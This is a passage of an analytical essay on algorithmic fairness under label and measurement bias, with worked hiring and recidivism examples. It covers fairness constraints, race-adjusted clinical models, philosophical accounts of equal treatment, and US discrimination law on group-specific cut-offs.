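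Ignoring the group gives better decisions here. With 60% mislabelling in group b, a group-blind employer who fits one rule to all the appraisals gets a cut-off of 54.6 and a true error of 18.3% in both groups, compared with an average of 32.9% for the group-aware rule. Knowing the group never hurt in the earlier comparisons, but those used known probabilities of the outcome the employer cared about.

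Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a general condition for leaving a feature out. Compare people who match on all the other features. If the feature is then correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, a model trained on the recorded outcome generally predicts the true one better without it. (Their simplest version of the result assumes that the prediction is linear in the feature.)

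One example is a model that predicts crime from arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

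### Can a fairness constraint repair the damage?

Random mislabelling multiplies every class probability in group b by the same number, so the order of people within the group stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. An employer who knew that managers had mislabelled 60% of the qualified trainees in group b could apply a threshold of 0.2 to the group's recorded probabilities and hire the same people it would have hired with correct labels. This group-specific rule corrects for an injustice in the records.

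Employers rarely know the size of the distortion. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask whether a fairness constraint can lead to the right rule without that knowledge. They mainly study equal opportunity, the requirement that qualified people in each group have the same chance of a yes. Their model makes strong assumptions:

- The data on group a are accurate, and there are enough data to ignore sampling error.
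- The truly best rule selects the same share of each group.
- That rule is wrong about a share δ of people, below one half, and its mistakes fall at random. In both groups, everyone it selects therefore has a class probability of 1 − δ and everyone it rejects has a class probability of δ.
- Qualified members of group b enter the records with probability β₊ and unqualified ones with probability β₋. Managers then mislabel a share ν of the qualified ones, regardless of their features.

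Together, the second and third assumptions imply equal base rates. The truly best rule still satisfies equal opportunity when the employer checks it on the biased records. Some of the group's real positives are missing from those records, but the recorded ones are a random sample, so the rule accepts the same share of them as of all the real positives.

The remaining danger is that some other rule that satisfies the constraint looks more accurate on the records. Write r for group b's share of the population. Blum and Stangl prove that the truly best rule wins if

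(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₊(1 − 2ν) − δβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₋ − δβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first expression is proportional to the recorded accuracy gained by accepting the people the best rule accepts, instead of rejecting them. Group a contributes the first term and group b the second, which can be negative. If the sum is negative, the constrained rule rejects everybody in both groups. The second inequality applies the same test to the people the best rule rejects. If it fails, the constrained rule accepts everybody.

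Suppose half of each group passes an interview, and 90% of those who pass and 10% of those who fail are qualified, so δ = 0.1. The records include everyone, but managers wrongly gave bad appraisals to 60% of group b's qualified members. Only 36% of group b's members who passed have a good appraisal, so an unconstrained rule rejects the whole group. Under equal opportunity, the employer could do that only by rejecting everyone in group a as well, which would add many errors on group a's accurate records. The constraint therefore leads to the right rule, which accepts everyone who passes, as long as group b makes up less than 74% of applicants. If group b makes up at most a quarter of applicants and δ is below 1/3, the constraint leads to the right rule for any amount of this kind of bias.

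With the test scores, equal opportunity only partly fixes the problem. It requires a single cut-off, because qualified people in both groups have the same distribution of scores. The cut-off that best fits the records is 54.6, which the group-blind employer also chose. This is much better than refusing all of group b, but the right cut-off is 50. Blum and Stangl's theorem doesn't apply because many applicants have class probabilities close to one half.

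Sharma and Deshpande relax this assumption in two ways. They let the class probabilities vary, as long as nobody's is between δ and 1 − δ. If some people do fall in that range, the rule may abstain on them. In the hiring example, the employer would have to refer the roughly 22% of applicants who score between 45.4 and 54.6 to a human decision-maker. The constrained rule decides correctly about everyone else.

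Other remedies work in fewer cases:

- **Equalised odds** adds the requirement that unqualified people in each group have the same chance of a yes. Blum and Stangl show that it works if qualified people are merely missing from the records, but not if managers mislabelled them. A qualified person whom the best rule correctly accepts then looks like a false positive, so the best rule appears to violate the requirement.
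- **Equal selection rates** fail when qualified people are missing. Suppose the best rule is never wrong and selects half of each group, but half of group b's qualified members are absent from the data. On those data the rule selects only a third of group b. Sharma and Deshpande find that equal selection rates can work in other cases, such as when labels are wrong but nobody is missing.
- **Reweighting** counts group b's recorded positives more heavily until their share matches group a's. It can correct either missing people or wrong labels, but not always both. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group b are qualified, managers mislabel 50 of them, and 200 of the 300 unqualified people are missing. The records then show 50 positives among 200 people. This is the correct 25%, so reweighting changes nothing, although half of the positive labels are gone.

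The assumption of equal base rates matters most. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the undistorted data in Blum and Stangl's model are perfectly fair by construction, so the equal opportunity constraint can recover the best rule only because that rule already satisfies it. If 20% of group b really is qualified, as in the original hiring case, the constraint raises the overall error from 13.5% to 14.8%.

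### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

In the best-known case of label bias, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health-care costs, and because of unequal access to care, less was spent on black patients than on equally sick white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

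According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which reanalysed the case, models predicted costs equally well for black and white patients. An audit of predictive accuracy by race would therefore have found nothing wrong. Adding race to a model of costs could even have made the bias worse, because if black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, a more accurate model would predict lower costs for them.

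Changing the outcome the algorithm predicted reduced the bias without needing a separate rule for black patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

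### Features that are less reliable in one group

Features can be wrong even when the labels are right. Doctors use a family history of cancer to decide whom to screen, but they don't record it equally well for everyone. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary-care patients, found that the availability and completeness of this information differed significantly by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

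Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the consequences for predicting colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, although they developed the cancer slightly more often.

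Among white participants, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years. Among black participants the ratio was 0.98, so reported family history had almost no predictive value. A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight in both groups, and its odds ratio was 1.26. That is too low for white participants and too high for black participants, so the model underestimated the risk for black participants who reported no family history.

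Zink and colleagues then added race to the model, both on its own and in combination with family history:

| | Race-blind | Race-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The race-adjusted model ranks people barely better within each group, but its risk estimates are more accurate for both. The race-blind model underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants'. If doctors screened the half of patients with the highest estimated risk, they would screen more black patients using the race-adjusted model.

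Poor recording of family history probably explains only part of this. If some black participants failed to report a history, those who did report one would still have a raised risk. If the true share with a family history were 8.4% in both groups and the unreported cases were a random selection, under-reporting would lower the ratio only from 1.74 to about 1.71, still far from 0.98. Mistaken reports or differences in screening might account for more. The adjusted model also gives black participants without a reported history 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants, which Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including access to care and environment. The model can correct the predictions without identifying the cause, provided that the cancer diagnoses are reliable. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may not help if the label is biased, and they found that their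 family history result held under other definitions of the outcome.

Another common response to a feature that predicts less well in one group is to drop it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of stable housing, which might predict reoffending less well for minorities. They note that a model with race as an input can in theory give the feature the right weight for each group, while dropping the feature throws away information that is useful for some people.

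Unequal measurement is especially damaging when a rule has to be both group-blind and fair. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) compares two tests for an employer who sees only whether each applicant passed or failed. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, and half of each group is qualified. The first test misclassifies 10% of each group. The second misclassifies no one in one group and 20% of the other. Without a fairness constraint, the employer does best to hire everyone who passes, and the overall error rate is 10% with either test.

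The first test already satisfies equalised odds. With the second, suppose the employer hires a share p₁ of those who pass and p₀ of those who fail. Unqualified people in the well-measured group all fail, so their chance of being hired is p₀. In the other group, 20% of unqualified people pass, so their chance is 0.8p₀ + 0.2p₁. Equalised odds requires these chances to be equal, which happens only if p₀ = p₁, so the employer has to ignore the test. This raises the error from 10% to 50%, and the error would rise to 50% however small the difference in reliability.

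This collapse depends on the employer not knowing each person's group. An employer who did know could satisfy equalised odds by reversing a random 20% of the decisions in the well-measured group. The error rate would then be 20% in both groups, but the change would harm the well-measured group without helping the other.

### How a single threshold can hide discrimination

A decision-maker can also measure one group badly on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants but applies the same rule to everyone, detaining anyone with at least a 30% risk of reoffending. Suppose 20% of both black and white defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal history and other information to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and assigns them all a risk of 20%.

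The scores are calibrated, meaning that in both groups, the share of people with a given score who reoffend matches that score. Yet the official detains no white defendants. If both groups had the same spread of true risk, with 40% of people at low risk, 40% at average risk and 20% at high risk, the official would detain 200 of every 1,000 black defendants and release 200 equally dangerous white defendants of every 1,000.

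Hiding information helps a group if its average member falls on the favourable side of the threshold and harms it otherwise. Lenders who practised redlining exploited the second case by judging applicants by neighbourhood alone, so that creditworthy minority applicants in poor areas looked like bad risks.

An auditor who has only the scores and the outcomes can't tell whether someone left out useful information about a group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that someone can add random noise to one group's data, refit the model and get scores that are still calibrated but bunched around the group's average. Scores for a group about which little is known look the same, so the auditor has to examine the model and its inputs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that organisations deliberately degrade data this way, but carelessness can have the same effect.

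A single probability threshold sets the same standard for everyone only if the probabilities are as good as the available information allows in each group. Pfohl and colleagues note that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be Bayes-optimal.

### Telling a real difference from a recorded one

In the original hiring case, 20% of group b appears to be qualified. The true figure could be 50% if three-quarters of the group's qualified trainees left for better jobs before anyone appraised them. One qualified person would then remain for every four unqualified ones. If the departures left the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, the appraisals would look exactly as they would if 20% of the group were qualified and nobody had left. No number of these appraisals would let a statistical method tell the two situations apart.

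Using a single cut-off of 53.1 instead of separate cut-offs of 50 and 56.9 leads to about 12 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants if the recorded difference is real, and about 15 fewer if it is not. In this example, the employer's choice depends mostly on which situation it thinks is more likely.

Pfohl and colleagues show that the best group-aware predictions remain correct if whether someone is missing from the data depends only on their features, or only on their group. The predictions can go wrong if it depends on the outcome, as it does when good workers leave early. The employer could count the missing trainees and see that something might be wrong, but the count wouldn't show how many of them were qualified.

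Mislabelling can show up in test scores. If managers had marked 60% of group b's qualified members as unqualified, group b's members with bad appraisals would average 47.5 on the test, compared with 40 in group a. This gap is evidence of mislabelling only if the test works equally well in both groups, because a test that overrated unqualified members of group b could produce the same gap.

The employer could get new, more reliable evidence by hiring 50 people from group b who score about 53 and having someone who doesn't know their group assess their work. About 16 of them would do well if 20% of the group is qualified, and about 32 if half of it is. The employer would make some bad hires this way, and the assessment would have to be free of the managers' bias.

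Researchers can sometimes check the recorded outcome against another measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared costs with illness. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite a study in which the racial make-up of people arrested matched both victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. For drug dealing in Seattle, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research based on surveys and direct observation, which found that police arrested black dealers at higher rates than white ones. Arrests can therefore be a fairly sound label for one offence and a badly biased one for another.

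Often no second measure exists. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, which recorded later arrests but not later crimes. They wanted to compare models that used a neighbourhood's level of policing as an input with models that didn't, so they had to simulate who reoffended under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime. Which model predicted crime better depended on the assumption, and they conclude that such choices often rest on assumptions nobody can verify.

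## Does a rule that differs by group treat people unequally?

The answer depends on what "equal treatment" means, and people use the phrase in at least three senses. When group membership helps predict who is qualified, no useful rule treats people equally in all of these senses.

### Three meanings of equal treatment

Most people accept that fairness means treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides of the dispute over COMPAS could appeal to this principle, because it doesn't say which likeness matters. For a decision rule, there are three main candidates:

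- **Blindness.** The rule does not take group membership as an input.
- **Same features, same decision.** Two people whose records match get the same answer, whatever their groups. This is treatment parity.
- **Same probability, same decision.** Two people who are equally likely to be qualified, given everything known about them including their group, get the same answer.

A blind rule always gives matching records the same decision, but a group-aware rule can do this too. In the training-course example, the most accurate group-aware rule never changes its decision because of an applicant's group.

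A single cut-off can treat people differently even when they are equally likely to be qualified. In the hiring case, someone from group a who scores 53 and someone from group b who scores 59.9 both have a 65% chance of being qualified. With the best single cut-off, 53.1, the employer rejects the first and hires the second.

| Rule | Blind? | Same features, same decision? | Same probability, same decision? |
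|---|---|---|---|
| Best blind rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unconstrained group-aware rule | No | Not in general | Yes |
| Group thresholds for equal selection rates | No | Not in general | Only within a group |
| DLP for equal selection rates | Yes, though its designer used the group in training | Yes | No, and often not even within a group |

The probabilities in the last column take the group into account. An employer who ignores the group when calculating them can say that the best blind rule also treats equal probabilities equally, but everyone who scores 53 then gets an estimate of 49%, when the true shares are 65% in group a and 31% in group b.

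A short argument shows why the hiring employer can't satisfy the last two columns together:

1. At any score, someone from group b needs 6.9 more points than someone from group a to have the same class probability.
2. If equal probabilities get equal decisions, a member of group b who scores x + 6.9 gets the same decision as a member of group a who scores x.
3. If equal scores also get equal decisions, the groups drop out. Everyone who scores x gets the same decision as everyone who scores x + 6.9, and therefore as everyone who scores x + 13.8, and so on.
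4. A rule that never prefers a lower score to a higher one must then hire everybody or nobody.

### One threshold as one standard

Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend the view that equal treatment means one threshold on risk. For detention before trial, their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Detention prevents violent crime, and detaining a person has a cost, c, that is the same for everyone.
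2. Detaining someone therefore does more good than harm exactly when their risk is above c. Once the court knows the risk, race makes no further difference.
3. The risk estimates are as accurate as the available information allows in every group.
4. A court treats people equally when it holds them all to the same standard on whatever justifies the decision.

The court should then detain everyone whose risk is above the threshold c and release everyone below it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that with race-specific thresholds, a court might release a black defendant and detain an equally dangerous white defendant. They treat this as one important consideration and say it is unclear which policy is best in any given situation. They also suggest ways to reduce the harm to black defendants while keeping one threshold, such as raising it for everyone or replacing jail with community supervision.

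The argument is easier to accept in Broward County than in the hiring case. Adding race did not improve the Broward model, so a single threshold on its scores ignored race and also came close to treating people with equal risk equally. In the hiring case, the employer has to choose between ignoring group membership and treating equally qualified applicants equally.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) supports the fourth premise with an imaginary jury. The jurors may convict a white defendant only if they find him guilty beyond reasonable doubt, but may convict a black defendant if he is more likely than not to be guilty. This is plainly unequal treatment. The required confidence can reasonably vary with how bad a mistake would be, which is why airport staff search travellers on a slight suspicion while juries need near certainty to convict. But where mistakes are equally bad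 for two groups, the required confidence should be the same.

Errors don't always do the same amount of harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a defendant who is the only person looking after her children. The philosopher Robert Long, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks fairness calls for different thresholds when the harms of error differ between groups. If a wrong yes does twice as much harm as a wrong no to members of one group, perhaps because they have no savings to pay bail, their threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The court would still apply a single standard, based on expected harm instead of probability.

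The fourth premise also has exceptions. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some travellers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar whom the encyclopedia cites, uses such cases to argue that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences between people. That works well at an airport because scanning a bag inconveniences each traveller very little, but an employer with a limited number of jobs can't give every applicant the same answer.

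Some philosophers apply the single standard to the scores. According to the encyclopedia, Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score means different things in different groups. This requirement would count against the blind employer's estimate of 49% for everyone who scores 53. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, denies that calibration is necessary. Hellman thinks that giving scores the same meaning across groups mainly helps a decision-maker know what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do.

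Hellman's own test compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. The hiring case shows how misleading this ratio can be:

| Rule | Unqualified people hired, a and b | Qualified people refused, a and b | Ratio, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained group-aware rule | 16% and 4.5% | 16% and 38% | 1.0 and 0.12 |
| Best blind rule | 9.5% and 9.5% | 24.5% and 24.5% | 0.39 and 0.39 |

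The group-aware employer gives both kinds of mistake equal weight in both groups, yet its ratios for the two groups are far apart. The blind employer's ratios match, although its single cut-off amounts to a much higher probability threshold in group a than in group b. Hellman recognises that different base rates cause unequal ratios. She treats unequal ratios as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether past injustice produced the difference, not as proof of unfairness.

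### Judging people by the average of their group

The applicant from group b who scored 53 could accept all of this and still complain that the employer refused them because fewer people in their group are qualified, even though the test gives the same evidence about both applicants. Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes a similar case in which employers hesitate to promote women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. This seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving.

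The usual reply is that every prediction works this way. A qualified applicant who scores 40 on a bad day also loses out because many unqualified people score 40. Anyone who objects to judging people by the average of their group has to explain why it isn't also wrong to judge them by the average of everyone with their score.

A fair employer arguably treats applicants as individuals, but philosophers disagree about what that involves. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* quotes a 2011 definition by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, on which treating someone as an individual means letting "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" inform how one treats them. On this definition, the group-aware employer treats the applicant from group b as an individual, while the blind employer does not, because it discards relevant information.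 The group-aware rule may still be wrong all things considered. The encyclopedia lists Lippert-Rasmussen among those who think equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences.

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, objects that this definition turns a complaint about disrespect into a general demand to use evidence carefully. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson (2020) notes that treating people as individuals can just mean deciding case by case, which one could also do with dogs by testing each of them for safety. For Eidelson, the moral demand is to respect a person as someone who shapes their own life. This requires paying attention to evidence of the choices by which they have shaped it, but it never requires leaving out facts that are true and relevant.

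By this standard, an employer who refused everyone in group b because only 20% are qualified would fail to respect them, since nothing they had done could affect the decision. An employer who gives the test score its full weight and also considers the group does better, at least if the score reflects things like effort and study. Eidelson adds that in a society with racial bias, an employer may need to consider race to interpret a person's record properly. With the test that takes 5 points from everyone in group b, for example, an employer who ignores the group underrates what its members have achieved.

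Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the right idea, because someone who wrongfully locks a person up disregards that person's autonomy but not obviously their individuality. They also think Eidelson's account makes it incidental that the complaint is about groups. They propose that treating someone as an individual means treating them as an agent with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. In their main example, a head of admissions discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, and so ignores what Muhammad's own record could show about him. The group-aware employer makes this mistake less completely, because an applicant from group b with a high enough score still gets the job.

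Hellman instead distinguishes uses of race by the kind of generalisation they rely on. Her argument is about American constitutional law, but the distinction is also useful morally. Police who search for a black suspect because a witness described one rely on a generalisation about witnesses, while police who watch black men more closely because they think black men commit more crime rely on a generalisation about black men. Hellman thinks an algorithm that uses race to decide how much weight to give housing stability is more like the first case, because it generalises about what unstable housing indicates for people of each race instead of inferring anything directly from race.

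This distinction corresponds fairly well to the two parts of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio and the class prior. A person's group can change either or both. Correcting a test that underrates group b changes only the likelihood ratio. Requiring a score of 56.9 from group b because fewer of its members are qualified changes only the prior, so it is the kind of generalisation that people object to. Real models often make both changes at once, so someone who accepts the first but not the second would have to separate them.

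The history behind the prior may matter too. Hellman describes a parole board that knows victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. If the board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, its prediction may be accurate, but it uses one injustice to justify further bad treatment, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. If fewer members of group b are qualified because the state gave them worse schools, the group-aware employer also compounds an injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, thinks at least some of this argument's appeal comes illegitimately from a separate duty of proportionality. The argument also applies to blind rules, since a blind cut-off compounds the injustice if bad schools lower people's test scores.

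### Should a decision-maker set group thresholds openly?

An employer that wants to equalise hiring rates can set a separate threshold for each group or train a disparate learning process (DLP). *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* gives four reasons to prefer thresholds, leaving legal questions aside. Three follow from the results described earlier: thresholds make the fewest mistakes for given selection rates, preserve the ordering within each group, and can avoid any losses for the disadvantaged group. The fourth is that policymakers can see how thresholds affect individuals, which is harder to work out from a DLP's tuning parameters.

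In the hiring case, equal hiring rates mean that people from group a must be at least 82% likely to be qualified to be hired, while people from group b need only be 18% likely. Anyone can understand those two thresholds and argue about them. An employer using a DLP could describe the same aim as a limit on a covariance, which hardly anyone outside the company would understand. Openness may therefore make a policy less likely to survive, which Lipton and colleagues don't discuss. But expecting people to reject a policy once they understand it is a poor reason to hide it.

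The four reasons support thresholds over DLPs once someone has chosen the selection rates. They don't show that equal rates are worth having, and the main objection to thresholds is often an objection to the rates themselves. Under equal rates, about 125 of every 1,000 applicants from group a are qualified people who lose a job they would have got under the unconstrained rule, though they have done nothing to disadvantage group b. But a DLP that uses partly informative addresses causes a similar loss, because it hires about as few people from group a. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that people may regard open thresholds as discrimination in some settings, and give the example of Asian students in America, whom they describe as both over-represented in higher education and discriminated against.

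When a court releases more dangerous defendants to equalise detention rates, some of them will also hurt other people, often people of their own race. The legal scholar Aziz Huq therefore wants to count the effects on the whole minority group, including victims. Hellman disagrees. Suppose an exam wrongly fails many well-prepared men, and men who never took it get jobs more easily as a result. This doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. If she is right, safer streets for black residents can't make an unfair rule fair to black defendants, though they may still be a good reason to accept it.

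Another objection is that classifying people by race or sex is wrong in itself, even if it reduces mistakes. Eidelson's account of respect suggests that this isn't generally true, but he thinks conventions can make such classification wrong. Looking away from someone isn't inherently rude, for example, but it can be an insult where people take it as one. Official racial distinctions can likewise be disrespectful if people take them as an insult, even though they conflict with no deeper principle. Eidelson sees something tragic in this when it blocks useful policies, and thinks people may have reason to change the conventions.

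This is probably the strongest moral reason to prefer a DLP to open thresholds, because people can by convention view the two differently even when their effects are similar. But that reason may not last once people learn how the model works. A woman who learns that an employer hired her because its model used her long hair as a proxy for being female may feel no more respected than if the employer had asked her sex.

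Blindness may also help restrain employers who can't be trusted to know applicants' groups. Suppose a group-aware employer who dislikes group b claims that only 5% of its members are qualified, when the true figure is 20%. The cut-off for group b rises from 56.9 to 64.7, and a qualified member's chance of being hired falls from 62% to 32%. Nothing changes for group a. If the employer had to use one cut-off for everybody, the same lie would raise it only from 53.1 to 54.8, and the employer would lose good applicants from group a as well. It is also easier for an inspector to check that a program doesn't take group as an input than to check that it uses accurate priors.

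The protection a blind rule gives depends on the other features. It would have stopped the imaginary official who ignored only white defendants' criminal histories, but not redlining, because the lenders never needed to ask an applicant's race. Blindness restrains decision-makers best when the features reveal little about group membership, and a DLP then has little information about group membership to use.

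### Two applicants who score 53

The four rules disagree about the two applicants who both scored 53:

| Rule | Applicant from group a, 65% likely to be qualified | Applicant from group b, 31% likely to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind rule | Refused | Refused |
| Unconstrained group-aware rule | Hired | Refused |
| Group thresholds for equal hiring rates | Refused | Hired |
| DLP for equal hiring rates, 80% informative addresses | Hired only if living in the east | Hired only if living in the east |

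The DLP is the hardest rule to defend to these two applicants, because the fact that decides between them has nothing to do with either one's ability. An employer using any of the other rules can give the rejected applicant a reason. The blind employer can say that everyone with that score got the same result, and the unconstrained employer can say that the other applicant was more likely to succeed. The employer who equalises rates has to appeal to something outside the comparison, such as the value of a mixed workforce or a debt owed for past injustice.

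The unconstrained employer's answer is also weaker if better evidence was easily available. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition refers to information that is reasonably available, and Eidelson's account requires attention to a person's own choices. Suppose the employer could interview people who score 53, and the interview is as informative as the test. It would then hire those from group b who score about 54 or more in the interview. That would include 73% of the qualified ones, compared with none under the test alone, and only 8% of the unqualified ones. Both accounts imply that the employer should hold the interview before relying on the group's average.

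### A postcode that reveals the group

Suppose 99% of group b lives in one postcode, 99% of group a lives in another, and postcode is unrelated to qualification within each group. An employer who cares only about accuracy and never asks anyone's group would set a cut-off of 56.8 in group b's postcode and 50.1 in group a's. Each is within 0.1 points of the group-aware rule's cut-off for that group. The postcode rule is blind to group and gives matching records the same decision, but it decides almost every case as the group-aware rule would.

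Anyone who thinks that the group-aware rule wrongs the applicant from group b should therefore have trouble accepting the postcode rule. Adding the postcode changes the decision for few people, mainly those who live among the other group. Some of them have a new complaint, such as a member of group a who scores 53 but lives in group b's postcode, and who would get the job under the group-aware rule but not under the postcode rule. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Grant uses the term evidentiary unfairness for a similar problem, in which people who would repay a loan but live in a poor area have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours.

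Someone could still distinguish the rules by motive, if one employer chose the postcode to keep group b out and another used it without thinking. Hellman doesn't think intentions should affect whether discrimination is morally permissible, though others do. The rules could also differ under Eidelson's conventions, because people may find a question about their postcode less insulting than one about their race.

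Some scholars doubt that blindness is possible. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about a model that predicts who will be a good programmer. The model has no data on sex, but it learns that a mathematics degree is a good sign. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, and this is part of what being a man or a woman socially involves, then the model has partly taken sex into account. Naftali Weinberger disputes this view of sex and race. Even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the degree differs from the postcode because it may help an employer judge who can program among people of the same sex, whereas the postcode indicates only a person's likely group.

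### Sex-specific medical cut-offs

Suppose a blood test for a disease reads 5 points lower in women than in men in the same state of health, just as the earlier hiring test scored group b 5 points too low. If half the patients of each sex are ill and the other figures match the hiring example, the most accurate cut-offs are again 50 for men and 45 for women. If a man and a woman both measure 47, only the woman is classified as ill, but she has a 60% chance of being ill and he has a 35% chance.

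With the best shared cut-off, 47.5, doctors would miss 23% of ill women and 11% of ill men. With separate cut-offs, they miss 16% of each. They miss more ill men this way, but fewer healthy men get treatment they don't need, and the total error falls for both sexes.

Few people would call this discrimination against men. The doctors apply the same probability threshold to everyone, and the disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex affects only what the measurement indicates. More importantly, patients mostly want a correct diagnosis, as their doctors do. A man who measures 47 has little reason to envy a woman who gets treatment with the same result, unless he thinks the test is wrong about him.

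Using race in medicine is more controversial. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, objects to diagnostic algorithms that make it harder for black patients to get care than for other patients "with identical symptoms". The objection relies on the principle that the same features should lead to the same decision. A defender of one probability threshold would reply that identical symptoms can indicate different risks, as they do in the blood test. That reply works only if the adjustment reflects a real difference in need. An adjustment can instead make disease look normal, as happened with the lung-function equations. A sex-specific cut-off would have the same defect if women's lower readings came from an untreated illness common among them.

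The medical case also doesn't apply to decisions in which people want a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. Hellman cites research by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, who argue that tools for predicting reoffending should use sex because tools that ignore it overestimate women's risk. A court that followed this advice with a single threshold could release a woman and detain a man with the same record. The man would have much the same complaint as the applicant from group b, because the court would be detaining him partly for what other men have done.

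## How does discrimination law treat rules that differ by group?

American employment law forbids employers to set different test cut-offs for people of different races or sexes, whether the aim is accuracy or equal hiring rates. It can also require an employer to justify a single cut-off if it leads to very different hiring rates for two groups. Lawyers disagree about whether disparate learning processes (DLPs), which use group membership in training but produce a group-blind rule, are legal. In 2026 the federal government took a position that would prohibit most of them.

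If groups a and b are races or sexes, the employer in the hiring case stands roughly as follows under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work:

| Rule | Disparate treatment? | Risk of a disparate-impact claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind rule, cut-off 53.1 | No, unless the employer chose it to exclude a group | Yes, because group b's hiring rate is 53% of group a's |
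| Unconstrained group-aware rule, cut-offs 50 and 56.9 | Yes | Yes, because the ratio is 32% |
| Group thresholds for equal hiring rates, cut-offs 57.7 and 49.2 | Yes | Little |
| DLP for equal hiring rates | Disputed | Little |

### Different cut-offs for different groups

Title VII protects "any individual" from discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A true generalisation about the person's group is usually no defence. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made female employees pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled for the women, since many of them would not outlive the average man. An employer who requires 56.9 points from group b because fewer of its members are qualified relies on the same kind of generalisation.

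In 1991 Congress added a more specific rule, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011). Employers may not adjust employment test scores, "use different cutoff scores for" the tests, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, sex or the other protected characteristics. Congress was reacting to race norming, the practice of reporting each applicant's score as a percentile within their own racial group. An employer who hires everyone above a given within-group percentile selects the same share of every group, just as it would by setting a separate score threshold for each group to equalize hiring rates.

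The ban also seems to cover corrections to a faulty test. If a test gives members of group b 5 points too few, as in the earlier example, an employer who lowers their cut-off to compensate is still using different cut-off scores. Courts have allowed some differences in standards for men and women. *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) concerned an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female ones. A federal appeals court held that such standards can be lawful if they are equally demanding for both sexes, because equally fit men and women perform differently. The court relied on physical differences between the sexes, so its reasoning would probably not help an employer who adjusts scores by race.

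Public bodies must also respect the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government decision depends on race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored way of serving it. In the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that earlier decisions had recognised only two such interests: preventing serious danger in prisons and remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. Predictive accuracy and equal selection rates are not among them. A court that set separate risk thresholds for black and white defendants, as in the Broward County calculations, would almost certainly violate the Constitution.

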